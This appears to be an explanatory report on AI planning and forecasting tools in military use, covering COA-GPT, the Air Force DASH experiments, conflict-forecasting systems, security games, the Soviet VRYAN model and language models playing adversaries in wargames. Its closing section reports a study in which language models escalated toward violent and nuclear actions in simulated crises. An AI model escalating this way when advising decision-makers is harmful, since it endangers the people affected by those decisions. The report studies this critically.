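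Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested COA-GPT, an early language-model planner from the US Army Research Laboratory that used versions of GPT-4. They and several colleagues had already tested reinforcement learning on the same scenario, so the two methods can be compared. The scenario used a modified map in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

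The model received short notes on doctrine, a description of the terrain, and the exact position of every unit on both sides. It could order each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The enemy followed a script. Its ground units went to fixed positions near the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, while its aviation unit flew a fixed patrol.

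For each version of the system, the model wrote five plans, and the game ran each plan ten times. Without human help, the text-only version scored higher on average than every reinforcement-learning program. A version that also read an image of the battlefield only matched them. After two rounds of human feedback, the best version's average was 3.4 per cent below that of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. The strongest reinforcement-learning program had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, whereas the language model wrote a plan in seconds.

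The fifty runs per version were five plans run ten times each. The game is mostly deterministic, so the repeat runs add little evidence, and each average depends mainly on the five plans. The human feedback also contained some of the tactics. Goecks and Waytowich gave the model the same two instructions each time, and the second was to send a scout to one bridge and split most of the force into two groups to advance on the enemy artillery.

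Friendly forces also lost more units under the language model's plans than under the reinforcement-learning programs or the human expert. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because their system gave its orders once, at the start, while the others could react throughout the battle.

The score was crude. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each retreat over a bridge. If all 16 units cross and destroy the whole enemy force but 12 are lost, the plan scores 210. It scores the same if they destroy nine enemy units and lose four. A commander who needs the force again the next day would not consider these results equal. The formula also gave no points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

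A search planner optimises for whatever its score and simulator reward, and it usually needs retraining when the map or the forces change. A language model can accept a new mission in plain English, but the plan it writes may be impossible to carry out. Park and colleagues therefore propose using simple rules to define the area of operations, language models to read orders and simulation to compare plans, partly because commanders need to see how the software reached its recommendation.

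### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the best-known trials of planning software with military users. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. A larger version in 2026, called MASH, joined several tools together.

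| Experiment | Task for the software | Teams building tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | List the actions that are possible, permitted and desirable against something on the battlefield | 4 companies, 1 military team |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Rank the weapon systems available to destroy a target | 6 companies, 1 military team |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action, including supporting forces | 6 companies, 1 military team |
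| MASH, May 2026 | Perform all three tasks in sequence | 6 companies, 1 military team |
| DASH, July 2026 | Help with ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer | Not published |

Most of the public figures come from the Air Force. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office, that crews in DASH-1 made decisions seven times faster with the software. The tools produced three times as many valid solutions as the crews did alone, with a similar error rate. But the crews worked without the software first and then used it on similar scenarios, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

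The speed figures for DASH-2 vary widely. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from this that the software was 400 times faster per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the figure at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The eight seconds cover only generating the options, which a person still has to check.

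The task was to match weapons to targets, though Claude called the outputs courses of action. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. About 70 per cent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent.

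Claude was more cautious, telling reporters that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". If 70 per cent of 300 options are valid, about 90 are not. An officer who spent half a minute checking each option would need two and a half hours for one problem, so in practice the officer would look at the first few on the ranked list. The share of valid options among those few would be more useful than the overall share, but the Air Force has not published it.

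In DASH-3, human planners and software worked on problems that included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the human planners' plans. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, while the software took less than one.

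These figures come from an experiment in which the organisers deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). They therefore do not show that trained staff get half their plans wrong in ordinary work. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

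The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets of weapons and their chances of defeating particular targets. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had put all the data into a consistent form and translated the written parts for its software. The result shows what a tool can do when its developers have had time to prepare clean, complete inputs, which a headquarters in combat would rarely have.

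The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the human planners as a whole. The Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the percentages. A rate of 97 per cent could mean 29 valid plans out of 30 or 291 out of 300, and the first would be much weaker evidence. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who judged the plans, what criteria they used, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

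It is also unclear how finished a plan had to be to count as viable. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan forces can carry out.

In MASH, each simulation linked tools from different companies. The first tool listed possible actions, the second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third added the supporting forces. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each step were right 90 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

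The only specific figure from MASH is one captain's estimate that his team could complete five or six tasks with the tool in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes the participating airmen and Space Force personnel as expert evaluators. They were not independent, because they also helped to improve the tools, with the developers sitting directly behind them. Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

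The July 2026 experiment moved towards game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. This is closer to war than ranking weapons for a fixed target. But Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or viability. Viability will be harder to score, because experts can reasonably disagree about problems with no perfect answer.

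None of these accounts reports how the machine plans fared against a live opponent trying to defeat them. A plan can satisfy every judge and still fail because the enemy moves its air defences overnight. The accounts also don't report how the tools' performance changed when incoming reports were late, missing or false. Testers could measure this by giving a tool the same problem with progressively worse data.

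### Thunderforge

Thunderforge, the 2025 contract for theatre planning software, is meant to bring such tools into working headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, runs the project. The intended users, who include Indo-Pacific Command, would also test their plans in wargames.

The DASH results are weak evidence of how well Thunderforge will work, and the contract to supply the software is not evidence that its plans are good. DASH participants solved tactical problems within an hour, and their briefing contained the relevant weapons data. A theatre plan covers ships, aircraft, troops and supplies over a vast area for weeks or months. It depends on many more assumptions, including about whether allies will allow the use of their ports and airfields.

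### Where plan generators fail

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave an example of a subtle error from DASH-2. A tool could choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can block the sensor's view. A busy officer could easily miss the problem, because the aircraft, weapon and target are all real and the plan might work on a clear day.

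Programmers can add a rule against this mistake if someone thinks of it and the tool receives current weather data. DASH-3's simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools now choose the right sensor for a cloudy day.

A written explanation may hide such errors. Goecks and Waytowich instructed their model to explain why each plan was feasible and its risks acceptable. The model wrote each explanation before the plan was tested in simulation. The explanation can help a reader find the plan's assumptions, but the model can defend an impossible plan just as fluently.

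Language models can also invent facts, which is usually called hallucination. The War Zone's headline uses that term, but Claude's example was an omission. A model that invents facts might include a tanker aircraft that doesn't exist, or a missile range that appears nowhere in the briefing. Ordinary software can catch the tanker by checking every unit in the plan against a list of available forces. A false statement in the plan's reasoning, such as a claim that the enemy has no reserves nearby, is harder to catch.

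Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3. The tools worked from a data set that people had checked, which makes invented facts less likely. The strength of his observation depends on how many plans the team checked and how closely. A tool that invented a fact in 3 per cent of its plans would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing 100 plans with no invented facts. Ohlund also warned that language models may not recognise military jargon and acronyms.

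Errors in the simulator are more dangerous, because ranking tends to favour plans that benefit from them. If the simulator leaves out a bridge's weight limit, for example, plans that send tanks over the bridge reach the simulated objective sooner and rank higher. A search planner may find many such plans, because it looks for plans with higher scores.

Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose every plan has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate among ten plans will average about 65 per cent. Among 300 plans, it will average about 79 per cent, even though the recommended plan still has only a 50 per cent chance of success.

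Running the simulation more times removes only the error that comes from chance within the simulator. It doesn't correct a missing weight limit or an enemy who never moves. Goecks and Waytowich call their scripted enemy simplistic, and they want future simulations to represent the enemy commander's intentions. A language model could do this by playing the opponent, though it can also make mistakes. An easier precaution is to score the leading plans again in a second simulator built on different assumptions. A plan that ranks first in one and near the bottom in the other needs a closer look.

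A ranked list also doesn't show the plans that the software never generated. Software is unlikely to be able to generate every possible plan even for the small StarCraft battle, although Park and colleagues claim that current AI could do so if it had the right data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. If each of the 16 friendly units could only go to one of the four bridges or attack one of the 17 enemy units, there would be 21¹⁶ possible plans, more than a billion trillion. Goecks and Waytowich's model wrote five plans for each version of the system.

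Many of those possible plans would be nearly identical, and most would be bad, so a generator doesn't need to list them all. It is more serious when the generator's design rules out whole types of plan. In the StarCraft test, every unit received a single order at the start, so no plan could include tanks waiting until the mortar had fired, or a retreat if the first attack failed. In a chain of tools like the one in MASH, an action that the first tool leaves out never reaches the second or third.

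Software can also suggest options that staff might not have considered. A sergeant in the DASH-2 exercise told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft. The exercise made him consider a satellite, which could do the job without putting the aircraft in danger. But a satellite can appear in the tool's list of options only if someone has entered it in the data, and an officer who accepts the top option may never ask what is missing. Staff who sketch their own plan before opening the list can compare the two.

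## How an adversary's next move is predicted from data

A program that ranks courses of action needs an enemy plan to test them against and an estimate of how likely that plan is. In the earlier choice between a road attack and a flank attack, the program's ranking was right only if the enemy's most likely plan had a probability above 75 per cent. An adversary forecast estimates how likely a plan is, ideally as a probability for a stated period. Intelligence officers make such forecasts from experience, and software can make them in three main ways.

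| Method | Inputs | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning model | Records of past attacks and of the signs that came before them | Finds which signs were more common before attacks than at other times | The chance of an attack, or an alert |
| Event-data forecast | Dated and located reports of violence, with facts about the area | Finds how past violence and local conditions relate to later violence | A probability or a number of deaths for each place and month |
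| Game-theoretic model | Each side's options and what every outcome is worth | Finds the opponent's best reply to each thing the defender might do | The expected reply and the defender's best allocation |

A base commander who fears a rocket attack tonight would want a warning model. A staff deciding which parts of a region may need troops next year could use an event-data forecast. A game-theoretic model suits a defender with too few guards to cover every gate, because one calculation produces both the guards' schedule and the attacker's likely response.

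### Warning models and the base rate

To build a warning model, analysts divide the past into units, such as one district on one day. For each unit they record possible signs of trouble and whether an attack followed. A program then estimates how much more common each sign was before attacks than at other times. When new reports arrive, it combines the signs into a score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

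Suppose insurgents attack a district on 1 per cent of days, so the odds on any day are 1 to 99. Shops closed early before 60 per cent of past attacks but on only 10 per cent of other days, which makes early closing six times as common before an attack. When the shops close early, the odds become 6 to 99, a probability of about 6 per cent. If traffic on the main road also drops, which is four times as common before attacks, the odds rise to 24 to 99, a probability of about 20 per cent.

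That last step assumes the two signs are independent. If shopkeepers and drivers are reacting to the same rumour, the thin traffic adds almost no information and the chance stays near 6 per cent. A program that multiplies the figures anyway will give too high a probability, as the weapon-assignment formula does when two missiles carry the same wrong coordinates.

Raven Sentry, a military warning model, forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Thomas Spahr described it in the journal *Parameters* in 2024. A single accuracy figure for such a model could mean the share of attacks it predicted, the share of its alerts that were followed by an attack, or the share of all days it classified correctly. These shares can differ greatly when attacks are rare.

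Suppose a tool detects 90 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of quiet days. If attacks come on 1 per cent of days, the results over 10,000 days would be as follows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No attack | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15 per cent, come before an attack. The tool's developers could still truthfully advertise that it detects 90 per cent of attacks, or that it classifies 95 per cent of days correctly, although a program that never raised an alert would classify 99 per cent of days correctly.

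Only 15 per cent of the tool's alerts are followed by an attack because the base rate, the share of days with an attack, is low. There are 99 quiet days for every day with an attack, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Detecting every attack would raise the 15 per cent only to 17, while cutting false alarms to 1 per cent of quiet days would raise it to 48. If the same tool worked just as well in a district with attacks on 20 per cent of days, an attack would follow 82 per cent of its alerts. A unit that learned to trust the tool there could badly over-rely on it after moving to a quieter district.

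An alert that is right 15 per cent of the time can still be useful, because an attack is 15 times as likely on days with an alert as on an average day. On days without an alert, the risk is only about 0.1 per cent. Such a warning may be enough reason to double the guard for one night, but bombing the suspected attackers because of it would be much harder to justify.

*Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* tested a model that forecast highly destabilising events within 25 countries, over two separate two-year periods between 1990 and 2005. These crises occurred in about 6 per cent of the half-month periods, so always forecasting "no crisis" would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The model was usually right more than 90 per cent of the time. The study concluded that it missed too many crises, and that too many of its crisis predictions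 were wrong, for practical use.

### Forecasting conflict from event data

Event data record who did what to whom, when and where. People or programs extract them mainly from news reports. The US military's best-known attempt to forecast from event data is the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency started it in 2007, and the Office of Naval Research later funded it, according to *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a Predictive Heuristics blog post about the project.

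Ward and colleagues (2012) write that the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) was intended for the staffs of the combatant commands, the US headquarters responsible for whole regions of the world. It forecast instability in particular countries by combining statistical models with agent-based ones, which simulate how many individual people or groups affect each other. Lockheed Martin's product page of the same name presents the system as a way for commanders to allocate resources according to forecast risks and then track the effect, but this is the developer's description of its own product.

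Supporters and critics of ICEWS have both argued from single cases. *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, credits it with a success in Paraguay, where analysts forecast a possible domestic political crisis three months before parliament removed the president in June 2012. This success is weak evidence without a count of similar warnings that no crisis followed. A 2011 *WIRED* article criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring, but Predictive Heuristics points out that the project covered only Asia at the time.

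The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, is easier to judge because its developers publish their forecasts and code. Every month it forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, using data on past violence, economic and social indicators, climate, geography and political institutions. The most detailed forecasts divide the map into cells that span half a degree of latitude and longitude, about 55 kilometres on each side at the equator.

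In 2023 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to forecast deaths from fighting that involves at least one government. Entrants had to give a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, because an average of ten deaths doesn't show whether there is a small chance of a thousand. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that covered 13,110 grid cells in Africa and the Middle East and made each forecast in three steps.

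1. A program estimates the probability that anyone will die in a cell in a given month. It combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of questions about the data.
2. Another program, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if anyone did.
3. The software combines the two into 1,000 possible outcomes. If the probability of any deaths is 5 per cent, it draws 50 outcomes from the second program's estimates and sets the other 950 to zero.

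In an average month of the training data, fewer than 0.4 per cent of cells had any deaths, so a forecast of no deaths anywhere is hard to beat by much. On the competition's main score, Mittermaier and colleagues' model for the whole area improved on that forecast by 1 to 12 per cent in each year from 2018 to 2023. They argue from simulated data that such small differences reflect sizeable differences in forecast quality, because almost every cell is at zero whatever the method.

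The models are better at predicting where people will die than when. The forecasts for a map cell change little from month to month, while deaths come in bursts. For one Cameroonian cell near the Nigerian border, more than 99 per cent of the forecast outcomes were zero deaths, and then many people died. Elsewhere, the model predicted a higher risk for a whole cluster of cells near active fighting, but the violence reached only some of them.

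Past violence provides most of the predictive power. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports that a model using only past patterns of conflict did nearly as well over 36 months as the best combination of VIEWS models. Given one violent case and one peaceful case picked at random, the model would assign the violent one a higher risk about 93 per cent of the time. But its average precision was only 0.27, which roughly means that 27 per cent of flagged cases turned out violent, averaged over different alert thresholds. The two figures differ mostly because violent cases are rare.

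An even simpler method, "conflictology", did well in the VIEWS competition. It treats a place's monthly death tolls from the previous 12 months as the possible tolls for each coming month. PRIO reported that in February 2025, halfway through the year of live forecasts, conflictology led the rankings for both countries and cells. Mittermaier and colleagues' models later finished first for cells, so their added complexity did bring some benefit. By contrast, in their tests for 2023, a forecast centred only on each cell's last observed monthly death toll scored about 45 times worse than their model.

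Forecasts that rely on past violence also tend to predict danger over too wide an area. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with a new method, ShapeFinder, on the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells and ShapeFinder in each of 8, while 7 cells had that many. This is one example from a paper that promotes ShapeFinder, and the counts don't show how many of the predicted cells were correct. Still, a commander who reinforced all 19 cells would have sent troops to at least 12 that did not have more than seven deaths.

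PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. PRIO does not say how many a list of the previous year's ten deadliest countries would have got right, which is the obvious comparison. For 2026, VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, against 59,600 recorded in 2025 up to the time of the forecast, partly because the forecast included the possibility that the war would end. Its forecast for Sudan was 4,300, more than double the figure from a month earlier. The revision may reflect good use of new information, but anyone who had planned around the earlier forecast would have had to change their plans.

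The records behind all these forecasts are incomplete. Mittermaier and colleagues note that reporters can't reach every battle and that editors choose which ones to cover. A region can look peaceful because nobody reported the killings there, and a program trained on these records will forecast peace.

The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders. Canada's defence department and armed forces also started their own forecasting competition in 2024, with technical help from the VIEWS team. PRIO rarely learns what governments do with the forecasts because the subject is politically sensitive, so people outside those governments cannot tell whether the forecasts improved any decisions.

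### Security games

Warning models and event-data forecasts assume that patterns in the opponent's behaviour will continue. A game-theoretic model assumes instead that the opponent's choice depends on what the defender does. In a security game, a defender has too few patrols to protect every target, and an attacker picks one target to hit.

Suppose one patrol has to protect two airport terminals. The defender loses 8 points if an attack on the large terminal succeeds and 4 if an attack on the small one does, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. An attack on a guarded terminal fails. If the patrol always guards the large terminal, the attacker goes to the small one and gains 4. If it divides its time equally, the attacker goes to the large one and gains 4 on average.

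The best schedule is random, with the patrol at the large terminal two-thirds of the time. An attack there succeeds one time in three, for an average gain of 8 × 1/3, or about 2.7. An attack on the small terminal succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of 4 × 2/3, also about 2.7. Any other split of the patrol's time would let the attacker gain more on average. Here the software solves the allocation and the forecast together, because the likely target depends on where the patrol goes.

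The schedule also protects a defender who misjudges what the attacker wants. An attacker who prefers the small terminal for reasons the defender doesn't know still causes an average loss of only 2.7. Misjudging the size of the losses does more harm. If an attack on the small terminal would really cause a loss of 8 points, the average loss there rises to 5.3, whereas dividing the patrol's time equally would have kept it to 4.

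Los Angeles International Airport began using software of this kind, called ARMOR, in 2007. It set random times and places for checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in the terminals. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), airport safety experts supplied the values and linked them to the number of people an attack might kill. The paper's researchers knew of no earlier use of game theory to recommend security operations.

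The standard calculation assumes that the attacker watches the patrols, works out how often they visit each target and chooses the best reply. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) raises doubts about this assumption. The paper describes a small game in which a player who can publicly commit to a strategy should choose between two moves at random, with equal probability. If both players move at once, then in the only stable result that player always makes the same move. The best patrol schedule can therefore depend on whether the attacker is watching. The schedule in the terminal example doesn't depend on this, because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

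Real attackers also make mistakes. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports experiments in which novices and security experts played the attackers. Defenders did better when their software allowed for attackers' imperfect reasoning than when it assumed attackers calculated perfectly. The same paper says that evaluating these systems in the field was a major open challenge until a project on the Los Angeles Metro, which dealt with fare evasion as well as crime and terrorism. Fare evasion happens every day, so researchers can measure whether patrols reduce it. Terrorists attack airports so rarely that years without an attack show little about whether ARMOR works.

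An airport is also a much easier case than a battlefield, because its terminals stay in place and the defender can list them all. A brigade commander would have to list the routes, timings, feints and combinations of forces open to the enemy, then put a value on each result.

### VRYAN and the watch for a nuclear strike

The Soviet Union relied on a computer model to help warn of a surprise nuclear attack. In the late 1970s the KGB, its main intelligence service, reportedly told the country's leaders that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without such a model. The model was called VRYAN, short for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest public description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret review for the White House that the US government later released with parts blacked out.

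The KGB's VRYAN program reportedly held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. Its designers chose the factors they thought had decided the Second World War, and about 200 KGB employees entered new figures. The program fixed American power at 100 and calculated Soviet power on the same scale. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferred 70, and treated 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

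These numbers measured relative strength. To turn them into a warning, KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. The strength estimate may have been reasonable, since American simulations of the same balance suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. But better data on missiles could not have shown how often a stronger country launches a nuclear first strike, because nobody had a record of past first strikes to learn from.

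The KGB also told its officers abroad to watch for signs of an attack, in an operation called RYaN, which began in 1981. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses East German files on the operation. A 1983 telegram to the KGB's London office asked for information on evacuation sites, blood banks, and the heads of churches and banks. By the mid-1980s the catalogue of signs to watch for contained 292 indicators, and the East German service reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree.

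A list of 226 indicators produces alarming signs by chance. If each indicator looked abnormal in only 5 per cent of ordinary months, the watchers would see about 11 abnormal signs a month with no attack in preparation. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no evidence that the KGB or the East Germans ranked the indicators or gave them numerical weights, and they apparently never worked out how to deal with false positives. Some indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war.

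The instructions to collectors made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more, in what he called a vicious circle.

The earlier base-rate example shows how much damage such instructions can do. A sign that appears before 90 per cent of attacks and on 5 per cent of quiet days raises the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 15 per cent. Suppose officers who know that headquarters wants the sign start reporting it on 60 per cent of quiet days. A report now raises the chance to only 1.5 per cent, but a model with the old weights will still calculate 15 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the model cannot detect that the meaning of its input has changed.

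Nobody has shown that this happened inside VRYAN. Gordievsky's account is about the reporting from abroad, and it is unclear how much of that reporting reached the computer model. The East German files mention attempts to process the indicators by computer and software problems that apparently remained unsolved.

Military exercises could also set off many indicators at once. In autumn 1983, 16,000 American troops flew to Europe under radio silence for a series of NATO exercises. The last of these, Able Archer, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The exercises involved large troop movements by air, protective gear against chemical and nuclear weapons, and changes in communications, all of which were in the catalogue. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert during Able Archer.

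The forecasts' influence on Soviet leaders is less certain. The Advisory Board thought VRYAN might have impressed them because most had trained as engineers and the model appeared scientific. A censored passage in the Board's review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the rating falling below 40, but the Board found no sign that the model was part of any war plan. In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told his colleagues that he did not think the United States would dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason.

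A false alarm could still have had enormous consequences, because Soviet leaders, according to a CIA study of the war scare, wanted the warning mainly so that they could strike first. By August 1984 a KGB deputy director was discussing with the East Germans how to avoid being deceived by the indicators, and Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a real crisis. The monthly reports still continued until at least April 1989, long after relations had improved.

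American analysts, working without a computer model, erred in the other direction in 1984 when they stated a strong belief that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board concluded that the evidence did not support such certainty. It recommended that analysts set out each major explanation, estimate its probability, and separately assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Even an unlikely explanation might then justify a precaution, such as scaling down an exercise.

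### Why an opponent is harder to forecast than the weather

Someone who forecasts major attacks may wait years for one case to test a prediction against, while a weather forecaster makes a prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right. The next war may also involve different weapons and leaders. Mittermaier and colleagues note that no known combination of causes is enough to produce a conflict, and that very similar situations often end very differently.

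An opponent can also deceive the forecaster. In the example with 585 alerts, insurgents might learn which signs the tool uses and fake them on another 10 per cent of quiet days. The share of alerts followed by an attack would fall from 15 to about 6 per cent, and the defenders might stop responding. Or the insurgents could hide their preparations, so that the tool detects 30 per cent of attacks instead of 90. The share would again fall to about 6 per cent, but 70 of the 100 attacks would come without warning.

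Even an accurate forecast can change what the opponent does, which can make the tool look worse. Suppose the defenders send reinforcements after every alert, and this persuades the insurgents to call off 60 of the 90 attacks that the tool detected. The records will show 30 attacks after 585 alerts, about 5 per cent, and a detection rate of 30 out of 40 attacks, or 75 per cent. Both rates are lower than they would have been if the 60 attacks had gone ahead.

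Retraining can make a forecasting program less reliable when reinforcements sent after its alerts have prevented attacks. The new records show warning signs with no attack afterwards, so the program would learn that the signs are mostly harmless and raise fewer alerts. The defenders would then send fewer reinforcements, and the attacks would resume. To avoid this, a unit needs to record what it did after each alert. It can then compare alerts that led to reinforcement with similar alerts when no troops were available, though the comparison is biased because commanders usually keep their troops for the places that worry them most.

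Security games handle adaptation better because they calculate the adversary's reply in advance, but only for the moves and values that someone has entered. An attacker who learns that the guards change shift at six o'clock can attack then, an option that the terminal example does not include.

### Are frequent local attacks easier to predict?

Defenders of forecasting tools can argue that nuclear war is the wrong test of them. Roadside bombs and rocket attacks happen often, in known places, and a warning may need to cover only the next day or two. A program therefore has many cases to learn from, and the enemy has less time to change plans. The Afghan insurgency that Raven Sentry dealt with was closer to this kind of problem than anything VRYAN attempted.

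Alerts are more reliable when attacks are frequent. A tool whose alerts are right 15 per cent of the time when attacks are rare would be right 82 per cent of the time if attacks came on one day in five. Rarity was also a problem for VRYAN, which had no earlier nuclear strikes to base its predictions on.

The event being predicted is usually rarer when the area is smaller. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries, about 40 per cent of the total, with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. In the African and Middle Eastern data that Mittermaier and colleagues used, fewer than 0.4 per cent of cells had any deaths in an average month. A battalion commander needs to know which valley will see fighting in March, which is harder to predict than whether a country will see fighting this year.

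The VIEWS results support the reply for places more than for times. Mittermaier and colleagues' models used data at least three months old, so the results are not a fair test of a forecast for tomorrow. A tool with this morning's reports could predict timing better. It would need to be tested against a simple rule, such as expecting attacks wherever they occurred last week, because units in the area already know which roads are dangerous.

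Frequent attacks also give an opponent many chances to learn. Insurgents who lose men on a well-guarded road may move to one where they have never attacked. A long record of attacks on the old road is very little help in predicting when they will reach the new one.

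## How language models are used to play the adversary

A language model needs only a description of the situation to play the adversary, whereas a warning model needs a record of past attacks and a security game needs a list of the attacker's options and their values. A planner can write a page about a crisis, tell the model to act as the enemy commander and read its decision a few seconds later. Most research on this method uses wargames, in which players make decisions for governments or commanders in an invented conflict.

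### From a role to a forecast

The procedure usually has five steps.

1. The planner gives the model a role, such as the leader of a state, and describes that state's goals, forces and history.
2. The planner describes the crisis and often adds a menu of permitted actions, which may run from talks to a nuclear strike.
3. The model chooses an action, usually after writing out its reasoning. In a longer game, the other side moves too, and the model chooses again.
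4. The planner repeats the whole game, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer differently each time.
5. The planner counts how often the model made each choice.

In the earlier example, a battalion could attack along a road or around a flank. A planner might have a model play the enemy commander 100 times and find that it reinforces the road in 70 of those runs.

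One run can be enough to test a plan. If the model sends its reserve over a bridge that the staff had overlooked, they can check the map and change the plan, even if the model predicts this enemy poorly. Forecasting depends much more on the model's accuracy. To read an outcome that occurs in 70 of 100 runs as having a 70 per cent chance, the staff have to assume that the model makes each choice about as often as the real commander would.

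The count also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness the program allows. If the model answers with a single word, "road" or "flank", and picks "road" 70 times in 100 at a temperature of 1, it would pick "road" about 99 times in 100 at a temperature of 0.2. The planner could report either figure, although nothing about the enemy has changed.

Researchers can use these simulations to test whether a model escalates, whether it answers consistently, or whether it predicts what the real opponent would do. People often treat these as the same question. A model that attacked in every run would be aggressive and consistent, but it would be wrong about an opponent who was bluffing. Escalation is a serious fault in a model that advises a president, but it may be accurate in one that plays an aggressive enemy.

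### Do the models escalate?

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of eight fictional nations, loosely based on real ones. In each game, a single language model played all eight nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one starting with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

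They scored each action −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. Every model's average score was higher at the end than at the start in every scenario, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario. The paper reports this as a 256 per cent increase, but it is 156 per cent.

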